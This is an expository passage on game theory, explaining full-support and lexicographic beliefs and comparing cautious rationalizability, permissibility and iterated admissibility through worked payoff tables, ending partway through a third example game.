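# Cautious rationalizability, permissibility and iterated admissibility: what common belief in caution justifies

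## What does it mean for a player to be cautious?

In game theory, the result of a player's choice depends on what the other players choose, so each player has to form a view of what the others will do. A cautious player takes into account every action the others could take, even one that looks foolish or very improbable. Such a player therefore never picks a weakly dominated strategy, which is one that some alternative matches in every case and beats in at least one.

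Caution is a fairly simple idea for one person, but it becomes harder when every player is cautious and reasons about the caution of the others. Game theorists have proposed three procedures for finding what such players might do. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, introduced cautious rationalizability, which alternates between two kinds of elimination. Permissibility removes weakly dominated strategies once, and after that removes only strategies that do worse than some alternative in every case. Iterated admissibility keeps removing weakly dominated strategies until none remain. The three procedures can give different answers for the same game, and which one suits which players depends on exactly what the players believe about the game and about each other.

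### Games, beliefs and dominance

A finite strategic-form game has finitely many players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives each player a payoff for every combination of strategies. The players choose simultaneously. In the following game, from Apt's *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011), Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column. Each cell shows their payoffs.

| | L | M | R |
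|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | Ann 3, Bob 0 | Ann 2, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| **C** | Ann 2, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| **B** | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

Ann does not see Bob's choice, so she needs a *belief*: a probability distribution μ over his strategies. Her expected payoff from a strategy s is the average of her payoffs, weighted by that belief:

u(s, μ) = Σ μ(t) · u(s, t), where the sum runs over Bob's strategies t.

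Suppose she thinks M and R are equally likely and L is impossible. Then her expected payoff is ½ · 2 + ½ · 1 = 1.5 from T, 1 from C and 0 from B. T is her *best response* to this belief, since no other strategy has a higher expected payoff under it. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, count a player as rational when she plays a best response to her belief. This standard is modest because it doesn't require the belief itself to be sensible.

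Some strategies can be compared without any belief about the opponent. T gives Ann a higher payoff than B in every column (3, 2 and 1 against three zeros), so T *strictly dominates* B. T gives her one more than C in columns L and M, and both give her 1 in column R. T therefore *weakly dominates* C, meaning that it never does worse and does better in at least one column. For Bob, M strictly dominates R. M also weakly dominates L, because the two do equally well against C and B but M does better against T.

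A strategy can also be strictly dominated by a *mixed strategy*, a plan to choose at random with fixed probabilities. In another of Apt's games, Bob has two strategies, Left and Right, and Ann has three. Up gives her a payoff of 2 against Left and 0 against Right, Down gives her 0 against Left and 2 against Right, and Out gives her 0 against either. Neither Up nor Down strictly dominates Out, because each ties with Out against one of Bob's strategies. But tossing a fair coin to choose between Up and Down gives her an expected payoff of 1 against either strategy, so this mixed strategy strictly dominates Out.

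A strategy is *admissible* if no pure or mixed strategy weakly dominates it. In the three-by-three game, Ann has one admissible strategy, T, and Bob has one, M. The definition also works inside a smaller game. For a set X of Ann's strategies and a set Y of Bob's, *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) calls a strategy in X admissible with respect to X and Y if no mixture of strategies from X weakly dominates it when Bob's choices come only from Y. Removing strategies can change how the others compare. If R is removed, for example, T beats C in every remaining column.

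### Full-support beliefs

Weak dominance is defined by payoffs, not by Ann's beliefs. It is connected to caution through the beliefs that could lead her to play C. For any belief μ, T's expected payoff exceeds C's by μ(L) + μ(M), so C is a best response only if she is certain that Bob plays R. If she gives L even a one-in-a-million chance, T is strictly better than C.

The same holds in every finite game. Call a belief *full-support* if it gives positive probability to every profile of the other players' strategies, where a profile is one strategy for each of them. A strategy is admissible if and only if it is a best response to some full-support belief. This is Lemma 4 of Pearce's paper, as Catonini and De Vito (2023) state it in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*.

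One direction takes a line of arithmetic. Suppose a mixture σ weakly dominates s. For each profile t of the others, the difference u(σ, t) − u(s, t) is zero or more, and for at least one t it is positive. Average these differences with weights that are all positive, and the result is positive, so σ has a higher expected payoff than s. The payoff of σ is itself an average over the pure strategies in it, so at least one of those beats s as well. (Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, states the companion fact that a mixture is optimal under a belief exactly when each pure strategy in it is.)

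The converse is that every admissible strategy s is a best response to some full-support belief. To find such a belief, we can use a linear programme that chooses a mixture σ to maximise the sum of the differences u(σ, t) − u(s, t) over all t, subject to none of them being negative. The maximum is zero because no mixture weakly dominates s. Linear programming duality then gives a number λ(t) ≥ 0 for each t such that s maximises Σ (1 + λ(t)) · u(·, t) over all the player's strategies. Since every weight 1 + λ(t) is at least 1, dividing the weights by their total gives a full-support belief to which s is a best response.

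Strict dominance has a parallel lemma, which Dekel and Siniscalchi trace back to Gale and Sherman in 1950: a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief. Allowing any belief therefore rules out only strictly dominated strategies, while requiring the belief to give positive probability to every combination of the opponents' strategies also rules out weakly dominated ones.

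This is why game theorists treat avoiding weakly dominated strategies as the mark of caution. Brandenburger and colleagues describe a cautious player as one who takes all the others' strategies into consideration, so that "none is entirely ruled out". The probabilities she gives them can be arbitrarily small. Caution implies admissible play, but the converse is false. For example, T is a best response to certainty of M as well as to every full-support belief, so someone who sees Ann play T learns nothing about whether she was cautious.

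The lemma extends to three or more players provided that beliefs may be *correlated*, that is, a player may expect the choices of two others to go together. The proof assigns weights to whole profiles, and these weights need not be products of separate probabilities for each opponent. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, notes that Pearce proved the lemma for two players and remarked that the same proof works for more under this condition.

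An example shows why the proviso matters. Suppose Carol bets on Ann, who chooses Up or Down, and Bob, who chooses Left or Right. The bets Up-Left and Down-Right each pay 8 if Ann and Bob make the two choices named. The bet Match pays 4 in either case, and the option Safe pays 3 whatever happens. Match is admissible because, if Carol gives Up-Left and Down-Right probability 0.45 each and the two mismatches 0.05 each, Match is worth 3.6, which equals the value of either single bet and exceeds 3. Now suppose she treats the two choices as independent, with probability p for Up and q for Left. Match is always worth the average of the two single bets, so it can be best only if they are worth the same. That requires p + q = 1, and then Match is worth 8p(1 − p), which never exceeds 2, so Carol would take Safe instead.

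Hammond thinks correlated beliefs are entirely reasonable even when the players they concern cannot coordinate. Identical twins may each feel that they choose independently, while a third player who has always seen their choices match expects them to match again. Recent definitions mostly allow such beliefs, and when they are allowed, the lemma holds for any number of players.

### Rationalizability

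So far Ann has not asked why Bob would choose any particular strategy. She can play C as a best response to R, but it would be strange to expect R, because M gives Bob a higher payoff whatever she does. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce independently built a theory on this kind of reasoning. Bernheim assumes that players treat the choices of others as uncertain events and maximise expected payoff given some belief about them, and that this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). If Ann assigns positive probability to one of Bob's strategies, she must then be able to name a belief that would make it a best response for him. She must also be able to explain why he might hold that belief about her, and continue in this way without end.

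An elimination procedure gives the same result. It first removes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief. It then removes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the remaining strategies, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The strategies that survive are called *rationalizable*. In the three-by-three game, the first round removes B and R. C survives that round because it is a best response to the belief that R is certain, but with R gone, the second round removes C. Bob's L was a best response to C, so the third round removes L. T and M remain.

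A strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief, so rationalizability with correlated beliefs selects the same strategies as *iterated strict dominance*, the repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies. Bernheim and Pearce originally required beliefs to treat opponents' choices as independent, which can rule out more strategies when there are three or more players.

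Rationalizability narrows few games to one strategy per player. In Bernheim's example, each player has four strategies, and in the only Nash equilibrium (a profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others') both players choose their second. Both players' first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because these four strategies form a cycle in which each is a best response to the next.

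Rationalizability doesn't require players to be cautious either. Apt gives a two-by-two game in which both players get 1 unless Ann plays Bottom and Bob plays Right, in which case both get 0. Bottom is weakly dominated for Ann, and Right is weakly dominated for Bob. But Bottom is a best response if Ann is certain that Bob will play Left, and Right is a best response if Bob is certain that Ann will play Top, so all four strategies are rationalizable. Pearce brought full-support beliefs into rationalizability with his second procedure, cautious rationalizability.

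### Lexicographic beliefs

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) point out in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* that a decision maker with a full-support belief, a single probability distribution that gives every state positive probability, must trade off gains in any one state against gains in any other. A large enough prize in even the least likely state will outweigh a small prize in a nearly certain one. They wanted instead to describe a person who keeps unlikely states in mind without letting them override likelier ones.

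They use a *lexicographic probability system* (LPS), which is an ordered list (p₁, …, p_K) of probability distributions over the same states. The distribution p₁ is the person's primary hypothesis, p₂ the secondary hypothesis, and so on. Each option has a list of expected payoffs, one under each distribution, and the person compares these lists the way a dictionary orders words. The person prefers the option with the higher expected payoff under p₁. If those payoffs are equal, the person compares the payoffs under p₂, and so on down the list.

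Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a die. The primary hypothesis gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the secondary hypothesis gives each of the twelve edges probability 1/12. A "face bet" pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. An "edge bet" pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The face bet is worth v/6 and the edge bet 1/6 under the primary hypothesis, and they are worth 0 and 1 under the secondary. If v is even slightly above 1, the person takes the face bet, and the secondary hypothesis doesn't affect the choice. At v = 1 the bets tie under the primary hypothesis, and the secondary hypothesis breaks the tie in favour of the edge bet. No value of v makes the person indifferent. The corners have no weight under either hypothesis, so a person who wants to leave nothing out needs a third distribution, spread over the eight corners.

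*Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, the companion paper by Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), defines an LPS as having *full support* if every state has positive probability at some level. Suppose Ann holds such an LPS in the three-by-three game. Her primary hypothesis gives probability 1 to Bob playing R, and her secondary hypothesis gives probability 1/2 each to L and M.

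| Ann's strategy | Expected payoff under p₁ | Expected payoff under p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

Ann rules out B because it does worse than T and C under p₁. T and C tie under p₁, so she compares them under p₂, where T yields 2.5 and C yields 1.5. She therefore plays T. If she held only p₁, she would be indifferent between the two and could play C.

A strategy that is optimal under a full-support LPS is always admissible, which is why the weakly dominated strategy lost. If a mixture σ weakly dominates s, then σ does at least as well as s under every distribution in the LPS, and strictly better against some profile t. Because the LPS has full support, at least one of its distributions gives t positive probability. Under that distribution σ does strictly better than s, so s is not optimal.

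One can also reach this conclusion by combining the levels of the LPS into a single belief. For a two-level LPS, the combined belief is (1 − r) · p₁ + r · p₂, where r is positive. It gives every state positive probability and, if r is small enough, preserves every strict preference the LPS generated. How small r must be depends on the payoffs. In the example with Up, Down and Out, suppose Ann's primary hypothesis is Left and her secondary hypothesis is Right. Up has the payoff list (2, 0) and Down has (0, 2), so she plays Up. Under the combined belief, Up is worth 2(1 − r) and Down is worth 2r, so Up remains strictly better as long as r is below ½. With finitely many strategies, some small r always works, as Blume and colleagues prove for lists of any length. Since a single full-support belief is an LPS with one level, the lexicographic version of caution allows exactly the same strategies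 as the ordinary version. The lexicographic version also lets Ann regard one choice of Bob's as infinitely less likely than another without ignoring it.

### Types, states and events

Ann's LPS over Bob's strategies doesn't describe what she thinks Bob believes. Game theorists model this with *type structures*, which John Harsanyi introduced. Each player has a set of possible types, and each type specifies a joint belief about the other player's strategy and type. Because Bob's types specify beliefs about Ann, her belief about Bob's type determines what she thinks Bob believes, what she thinks Bob believes she believes, and so on. Dekel and Siniscalchi insist that types are only a device for modelling the hierarchy of beliefs that a player actually has.

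Here is a structure for the three-by-three game, with two types for each player and ordinary probabilities in place of LPSs.

| Type | What the type is certain of |
|---|---|
| Ann's a₁ | Bob plays M and is of type b₁ |
| Ann's a₂ | Bob plays R and is of type b₂ |
| Bob's b₁ | Ann plays T and is of type a₁ |
| Bob's b₂ | Ann plays C and is of type a₂ |

A *state* specifies Ann's strategy, Ann's type, Bob's strategy and Bob's type, so there are 3 · 2 · 3 · 2 = 36 states. An *event* is a set of states. If it concerns only one player, we can describe it by listing that player's strategy–type pairs. "Bob is rational" is the event that his strategy is a best response to his type's belief. Type b₁ expects T, and only M is a best response to T. Type b₂ expects C, and both L and M are best responses to C. So the event consists of the pairs (M, b₁), (L, b₂) and (M, b₂).

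"Ann believes Bob is rational" is also an event. It contains every pair in which Ann's type gives probability one to that list. Type a₁ does so because it gives probability one to (M, b₁), which is on the list. Type a₂ is excluded because it gives probability one to (R, b₂), which is not on the list. The event therefore consists of (T, a₁), (C, a₁) and (B, a₁). All three of Ann's strategies appear because the event restricts only her beliefs.

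Once a belief is an event, other players can have beliefs about it. Ann is rational at (T, a₁), (T, a₂) and (C, a₂), so both of Bob's types believe that she is rational. Only b₁ also believes that Ann believes Bob is rational, since b₂ believes that her type is a₂. *Common belief in rationality* means that the players believe one another to be rational, believe that the others believe this, and so on at every order. In this structure it holds only when the types are a₁ and b₁. Beliefs can still be mistaken, so if Ann's type is a₁ and Bob plays R, she wrongly believes that he is rational. The usual condition therefore requires rationality as well as common belief in rationality. Of the 36 states, only the one in which a₁ plays T and b₁ plays M meets this condition.

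Call a type structure *complete* if every possible belief about the other players' strategies and types belongs to some type. In a complete structure, the strategies consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality are exactly the rationalizable ones, with correlated beliefs allowed. Dekel and Siniscalchi credit this theorem to Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and to Tan and Werlang (1988). A smaller structure can yield fewer strategies, because leaving out types restricts what the players may believe. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) calls the link between common belief in rationality and iterated strict dominance the Fundamental Theorem of Epistemic Game Theory.

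To model caution, Brandenburger and colleagues give each type an LPS instead of a single distribution. They count a strategy–type pair as rational only if the type's LPS has full support and the strategy is lexicographically best under it. Belief must also be redefined, and they replace it with a notion called assumption. Papers differ on what the full support should cover. Suppose Ann's type a₁ has (M, b₁) as its primary hypothesis and an even split between (L, b₁) and (R, b₁) as its secondary one. Ann then considers every strategy Bob might play, but neither hypothesis assigns any probability to his being type b₂. Catonini and De Vito would call her cautious, since they require only that she consider all his strategies. Brandenburger and colleagues would not count her as rational, because they require full support over strategies and types together. Catonini and De Vito defend the narrower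 requirement because it concerns only the players' hierarchies of beliefs, whereas full support over types can depend on features of the type structure unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

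## What does Pearce's cautious rationalizability compute?

Pearce's procedure works on sets of strategies and uses ordinary probabilities, so it needs neither LPSs nor types. It combines rationalizability and full-support beliefs, both introduced above, by applying them in turn.

### Why Pearce added caution

A small game from Hammond shows a limit of rationalizability. Ann moves first. If she plays Stop, the game ends with 2 for her and 0 for Bob. If she plays Continue, Bob chooses between Share and Grab.

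| | Share | Grab |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | Ann 2, Bob 0 | Ann 2, Bob 0 |
| **Continue** | Ann 3, Bob 2 | Ann 1, Bob 3 |

Bob prefers 3 to 2, so he will play Grab if his turn comes. But Share is still rationalizable, because if Bob is certain that Ann will stop, his plan doesn't affect his payoff and Share is as good as Grab. Continue is then Ann's best response to Share, Grab is Bob's best response to Continue, and Stop is Ann's best response to Grab. All four strategies therefore survive, and Ann may continue in the hope that Bob will share, even though he has no reason to.

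Bob can plan to share only if he gives Continue probability zero, because Grab is strictly better at any positive probability. If Bob must hold a full-support belief, Share is eliminated, and Continue then gives Ann 1 while Stop gives her 2.

Asheim and Dufwenberg (1996), in *Admissibility and Common Knowledge*, report that Pearce discussed two kinds of "imperfect" behaviour: implausible choices at points in the game that the players do not expect to reach, and incautious optimisation. Bob's plan to share is an example of both. But Pearce read the strategic form as "a convenient representation of a perfectly simultaneous game", in which nobody sees another player's move before choosing. On that reading there are no unreached points, so only incautious optimisation remains. In Asheim and Dufwenberg's paper, as in Hammond's examples, the strategic form can stand for any underlying sequence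 of moves.

In his abstract, Pearce recommends the stronger concept, cautious rationalizability, for players who are known to be "not merely 'rational' but also 'cautious'". Because their caution is known, the players can reason about it in each other. *Refinements of Rationalizability for Normal-Form Games* (1997) lists cautious rationalizability among three main refinements of rationalizability, and argues that some of them still allow unreasonable outcomes.

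### The procedure

The definition below follows Hammond's notation, without the hats and player subscripts. For a belief π and a set X of a player's strategies, let B(π | X) be the set of strategies in X with the highest expected payoff under π. The procedure is as follows.

1. Let R⁰ be the rationalizable strategies of the whole game, one set for each player.
2. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let Aᵏ contain every strategy that belongs to B(π | Rᵏ⁻¹) for at least one belief π that gives positive probability to everything the others have left in Rᵏ⁻¹. These are the *cautious responses*.
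3. Let Rᵏ be the rationalizable strategies of the smaller game in which the players have only the strategies in Aᵏ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

The process stops because there are only finitely many strategies to remove. The strategies that remain are the cautiously rationalizable ones. Every player keeps at least one, since any belief has a best response in a finite set.

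In the game above, R⁰ contains all four strategies. A¹ contains both of Ann's strategies but only Grab for Bob, and R¹ contains only Stop and Grab.

In step 2, Bob's belief must give positive probability to every strategy Ann still has and zero probability to those already eliminated, so caution is relative to the current stage. He must also choose his response from the strategies he still has, a restriction that looks redundant at first.

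### Why removed strategies stay out

Ordinary rationalizability does not need the restriction. A belief about what survives two rounds is also a belief about what survives one round, so anything it makes optimal in round three was already optimal for some belief in round two. This fails for full-support beliefs, because a belief with full support over a small set gives zero probability to everything outside it and so does not have full support over a larger set.

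Pierpaolo Battigalli gave Hammond an example of the problem this causes. In this two-by-two game, which Apt also uses, both players get a payoff of 1 unless they play Bottom and Right, in which case both get 0. All four strategies are rationalizable, but Bottom and Right are weakly dominated, so the first round of cautious responses leaves only Top and Left.

Suppose instead that Ann could choose from all her original strategies in the next round. The only belief with full support over {Left} is certainty of Left, against which Top and Bottom both give Ann 1. Bottom would therefore return, and so would Right. Because both were possible again, the following round would remove them, and the procedure would alternate forever between ({Top}, {Left}) and the full game. With choices restricted to surviving strategies, Bottom cannot return, and the procedure ends at Top and Left.

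Instead of proceeding in rounds, one might look for a pair of sets in which each player's set contains exactly the best responses, out of all the original strategies, to full-support beliefs over the other's set. Börgers and Samuelson examined this condition in 1992. Hammond points out that such sets need not exist and need not be unique. Battigalli's game has two solutions, and Pearce's procedure gives neither. In the first, Bob's set is {Left}, so Ann's must be {Top, Bottom}, and Left is Bob's only best response to a full-support belief over those two strategies. The second exchanges the players' roles, so Ann's set is {Top} and Bob's is {Left, Right}.

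Hammond proves that the restriction never forces a player to settle for a second-best strategy because the best one has already been eliminated. The proof starts with any belief over the strategies the others have left in Rᵏ and perturbs it slightly so that all their strategies in Rᵏ⁻¹ get some probability. The induction hypothesis is that, for each perturbed belief, some strategy in Rᵏ⁻¹ is optimal among all the player's original strategies. Since there are finitely many strategies, one of them is optimal infinitely often as the perturbation shrinks to zero. That strategy is a cautious response, so it belongs to Aᵏ. Expected payoffs vary continuously with beliefs, so it is also optimal against the original belief and therefore survives step 3 as well.

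The restriction therefore only breaks ties. When Ann is certain of Left, Top and Bottom give her the same payoff, so she loses nothing by being unable to choose Bottom.

This lemma lets us describe the survivors without mentioning the restriction. A strategy belongs to Aᵏ⁺¹ exactly when, for every q from 0 to k, it is a best response among all the player's original strategies to some full-support belief over R^q. Bottom passes this test at q = 1, where only Left remains, but fails at q = 0, so it does not survive. A cautiously rationalizable strategy must pass at every stage, starting with R⁰, but the beliefs that support it may differ from stage to stage.

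### The procedure as rounds of dominance

When players may hold correlated beliefs, dominance tests can replace the search through beliefs. Steps 1 and 3 are then the same as iterated strict dominance. Step 2 removes exactly the strategies that are weakly dominated in the remaining game, by Pearce's Lemma 4 applied to that game. By Hammond's theorem, which combines these two facts, a strategy is cautiously rationalizable with correlated beliefs if and only if it survives repeated rounds of deletion. Each round removes strictly dominated strategies until none remain, then removes all weakly dominated strategies once. The rounds continue until nothing changes.

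Hammond calls this routine cautious because it removes weakly dominated strategies only when no strictly dominated ones are left. Suppose one of Ann's strategies does worse than another only against a choice that is strictly dominated for Bob. The routine removes that choice before it applies weak dominance, so Ann's two strategies are then tied and both stay.

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, define cautious rationalizability directly by these rounds of dominance, and note that this modifies the original definition, which required independent beliefs. The change can matter with three or more players, as in Carol's bet, but Battigalli pointed out to Hammond that it does so only if some player has at least three strategies. If a player has only two, a strategy that does better than the other against at least one profile of the opponents' strategies is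 a best response to a belief that puts nearly all its probability on that profile, and such a belief can treat the opponents' choices as independent.

### An outside option

Hammond applies the routine to a game adapted from one by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Ann can play Away, which ends the game with a payoff of 2 for each player. Otherwise she enters a second stage, in which she chooses Up or Down while Bob chooses Left or Right. Both players always receive the same payoff, so each cell shows only one number.

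| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Away** | 2 | 2 |
| **Up** | 3 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1 |

The obvious play is Up and Left, but Away and Right also form a Nash equilibrium. If Ann expects Right, she does best to stay away, and if she stays away, Bob's choice makes no difference. This equilibrium is also *sequential*, a stricter condition that requires choices to be optimal even at points that play never reaches, given some reasonable belief about how play got there. Right meets this condition because Bob could regard Ann's entry as a mistake and expect Down after it.

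The routine disposes of this equilibrium in three moves.

- **Strict dominance.** Away gives Ann 2 whatever Bob does, and Down gives her at most 1, so Down goes. Nothing else does yet. Away is still a best response if Ann gives Left a probability of at most 2/3, Up is one if she gives it at least 2/3, and Right is one for Bob if he is certain of Away. So R⁰ consists of Away and Up for Ann, and Left and Right for Bob.
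- **Weak dominance.** Against Away, Bob's two strategies tie at 2. Against Up, Left gives 3 and Right gives 0. Left now weakly dominates Right, which it did not do while Down was present, and Right goes.
- **Strict dominance again.** With only Left remaining, Up gives Ann 3 and Away gives her 2. Away goes, which leaves Up and Left.

Kohlberg and Mertens reached the same outcome by *forward induction*, in which a player infers another's intentions from the options she has passed up. If Bob gets to move, Ann has turned down a sure 2, which makes sense only if she plans to play Up and thinks Bob is fairly likely to play Left. Bob should therefore expect Up and play Left, and Ann, anticipating this, should enter.

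Removing Down corresponds to Bob's inference that nobody gives up 2 to get at most 1. The full-support requirement then makes him plan for Ann's entering, and so act on this inference, even if he is almost sure that she will stay away. Without this requirement, he could be certain of Away and would not have to consider the second stage.

Hammond thinks the forward-induction argument makes better sense for players who reason this way than for players in equilibrium. In equilibrium, the players already know what to expect, so Bob doesn't need clues and can treat Ann's entry as a mistake. But if Bob is uncertain which of several rationalizable strategies Ann will choose, he has good reason to look for evidence, including the option she declined.

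### When one round of weak dominance is not enough

The outside-option game needs only one round of weak dominance, but a game by Ben-Porath and Dekel, which Hammond also works through, needs two. Ann first decides whether to burn money, which lowers her payoff by 2. Bob sees what she did, and then she chooses Up or Down while he chooses Left or Right. The first letter of each of Bob's strategies is his choice if she burns the money, and the second is his choice if she keeps it. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's.

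| | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Burn, Up** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| **Burn, Down** | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −1, 5 | −1, 5 |
| **Keep, Up** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep, Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Keep-Down strictly dominates Burn-Down, and no other strict dominance follows. With Burn-Down gone, Bob has nothing to gain from playing Right after Ann burns, so in the first weak round LL weakly dominates RL and LR weakly dominates RR. Burn-Up now guarantees Ann 3 and strictly dominates Keep-Down, which leaves Burn-Up and Keep-Up against LL and LR. In the second weak round LL weakly dominates LR. Keep-Up then gives Ann 5 and strictly dominates Burn-Up, which gives her 3, so Ann keeps her money and gets her favourite outcome.

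Keep-Up passes all three stages of the stage-by-stage test, but Burn-Up passes only the first two. At the first stage, all four of Bob's strategies are possible, and Burn-Up is optimal if, for instance, Ann gives LR probability 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Burn-Up is then worth 2 and Keep-Up 1. At the second stage, only LL and LR are left, and Burn-Up is still optimal as long as the probability of LL is at most 0.6. At the last stage, Ann is certain of LL, and Burn-Up is no longer optimal.

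Ben-Porath and Dekel were surprised that a chance to destroy money helps a player who never uses it. Hammond is less surprised, and compares it with Thomas Schelling's house buyer, who improves his position with the seller by betting a third party a large sum that he will not pay more than a certain price. Although the bet changes the buyer's payoffs and the unused chance to burn money changes only what Bob can reasonably believe about Ann, both affect what the players expect to gain.

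### The ranking hidden in the rounds

Although the procedure gives plausible results, Hillas and Kohlberg are not persuaded by it. They object that it rests on an unstated assumption that a strategy eliminated in a later round is much more likely than one eliminated earlier, while strategies eliminated in the same round are in some sense equally likely. Removing only some of the weakly dominated strategies in a round could change everything that follows.

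Step 2 includes this assumption. Asheim and Dufwenberg explain that Pearce's form of caution makes every profile inside the surviving set infinitely more likely than any profile outside it. A game by Roger Myerson, which Hammond discusses, shows how much can depend on this. Ann first chooses whether to stop or continue. If she continues, Bob can exit or stay. If he stays, Ann chooses Up or Down while Bob chooses Left or Right.

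| | Exit | Stay, Left | Stay, Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Go, Up** | 2, 7 | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Go, Down** | 2, 7 | 1, 0 | 1, 8 |

No strategy is strictly dominated here. The first round of weak dominance removes Go-Down, which Stop weakly dominates, and Stay-Left, which both of Bob's other strategies weakly dominate. The second round removes Go-Up and Stay-Right, leaving Stop and Exit. If the first round instead removes only Go-Down, Exit then weakly dominates both of Bob's other strategies. Removing them together leaves Ann with Stop and Go-Up, each worth 2 to her against Exit. Bob gets 0 if she plays Stop and 7 if she plays Go-Up, so his payoff can depend on which strategies are removed first.

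In the unsplit version, Ann drops Go-Up because she treats Stay-Right as infinitely more likely than Stay-Left. There is a case for this ranking, since Right pays Bob more than Left whichever way Ann moves in the last stage. The ranking that leads Bob to exit is harder to defend. He has to treat Go-Up as infinitely more likely than Go-Down merely because Go-Down was eliminated a round earlier. But if he stays, Up is better for Ann only if she thinks he may play Left, which he has no reason to do. If she expects Right, she will play Down, and Bob then gets 8 by staying, compared with 7 by leaving. Hammond therefore prefers the solution in which Ann stops and Bob plans to stay and play Right. The payoffs are the same as under Stop and Exit, because the game still ends at Ann's first move, but Bob's plan is different. Hammond adds that he knows of no general theorem connecting forward induction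 with cautious rationalizability.

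## How do the three procedures differ?

In Myerson's game, splitting one round of deletions in two changed the result. Permissibility, iterated admissibility and cautious rationalizability all delete strategies by strict or weak dominance and differ only in when they use each test. S(G) is the game G without its strictly dominated strategies, W(G) is G without its weakly dominated ones, and S∞(G) is the game that remains after repeating S until nothing changes.

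| Procedure | Deletions |
|---|---|
| **Permissibility** | W once, then S∞ |
| **Iterated admissibility** | W, repeated until nothing changes |
| **Cautious rationalizability** | S∞, then W once, with the pair repeated until nothing changes |

Iterated admissibility is the oldest of the three, and Hammond traces it to Robin Farquharson's 1958 thesis on voting. The procedure for permissibility comes from Dekel and Fudenberg's *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (1990). They argued that slight doubts about the other players' payoffs undermine every round of weak dominance after the first. The table gives the correlated-beliefs version of cautious rationalizability. A strictly dominated strategy is also weakly dominated, so W always deletes at least as much as S.

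### Game 1: stopping after one round

Asheim and Dufwenberg use two small games to compare permissibility with iterated admissibility. This is the first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

No strategy in this game is strictly dominated, so the opening S∞ step of Pearce's procedure deletes nothing. U weakly dominates D, since the two tie against L and U is better against R. No other strategy is weakly dominated, because M is Ann's best reply to R, and Bob prefers L against M but R against D. All three procedures therefore begin by deleting D.

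Once D is deleted, L weakly dominates R, since L and R both give Bob 1 against U and L gives him more against M. Permissibility now deletes only strictly dominated strategies. There are none, so it stops with U and M for Ann and L and R for Bob. The other two procedures delete R. Against L, U gives Ann 1 and M gives her 0, so they then delete M and end at U and L.

Asheim and Dufwenberg think permissibility gives the better answer here. The argument for deleting R is that Bob should take M more seriously than D, because R does better than L only against D. But iterated admissibility eventually deletes M too, so Bob treats D as less reasonable than M merely because D was deleted first.

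A small change to Bob's payoffs makes the same deletion easier to defend. *Algorithms for cautious reasoning in games* (Asheim and Perea, 2010) gives a variant in which Ann's payoffs are unchanged, but Bob now prefers L against U, is indifferent against M, and still prefers R against D. Bob therefore has to compare the likelihood of U and D, rather than of M and D. Since U weakly dominates D, a cautious Ann always prefers U to D, which gives Bob a reason to think U more likely. All three procedures delete the same strategies as before, in the same order, because the change in payoffs does not affect which strategies are dominated.

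### Game 2: a case against stopping

In Asheim and Dufwenberg's second game, U and M give Ann the same payoffs.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

U and M both strictly dominate D, so every procedure deletes D first. Permissibility and iterated admissibility do so in their first round of weak-dominance deletion, and cautious rationalizability in its opening phase of strict-dominance deletion. L then weakly dominates R, as in Game 1. Permissibility again keeps R, because L and R tie against U. The other two procedures delete R. They then stop, because U and M both give Ann a payoff of 1 against L.

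This time Asheim and Dufwenberg side with iterated admissibility. U and M are both optimal for Ann whatever she believes, and D never is, so Bob seems to have good reason to regard D as less likely than either. Permissibility requires only that he regard D as infinitely less likely than one of them. He may therefore rank U as most likely, D second and M last, which makes R his best choice. Asheim and Dufwenberg consider this incautious.

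### Game 3: keeping a weakly dominated strategy

Cautious rationalizability and iterated admissibility agree in both of these games but disagree in the next one, which was constructed for this comparison. Bob's strategies in that game are l, r and d.

| | l | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **E** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

U strictly dominates E, and l strictly dominates d. U also weakly dominates D, but only because it does better against d. Neither l nor r dominates the other, since l is better against D and r is better against E.

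Permissibility and iterated admissibility both delete D, E and d in the first round. Ann then has only U left, and Bob gets a payoff of 1 from either l or r against U, so both procedures stop with U for Ann and l and r for Bob.

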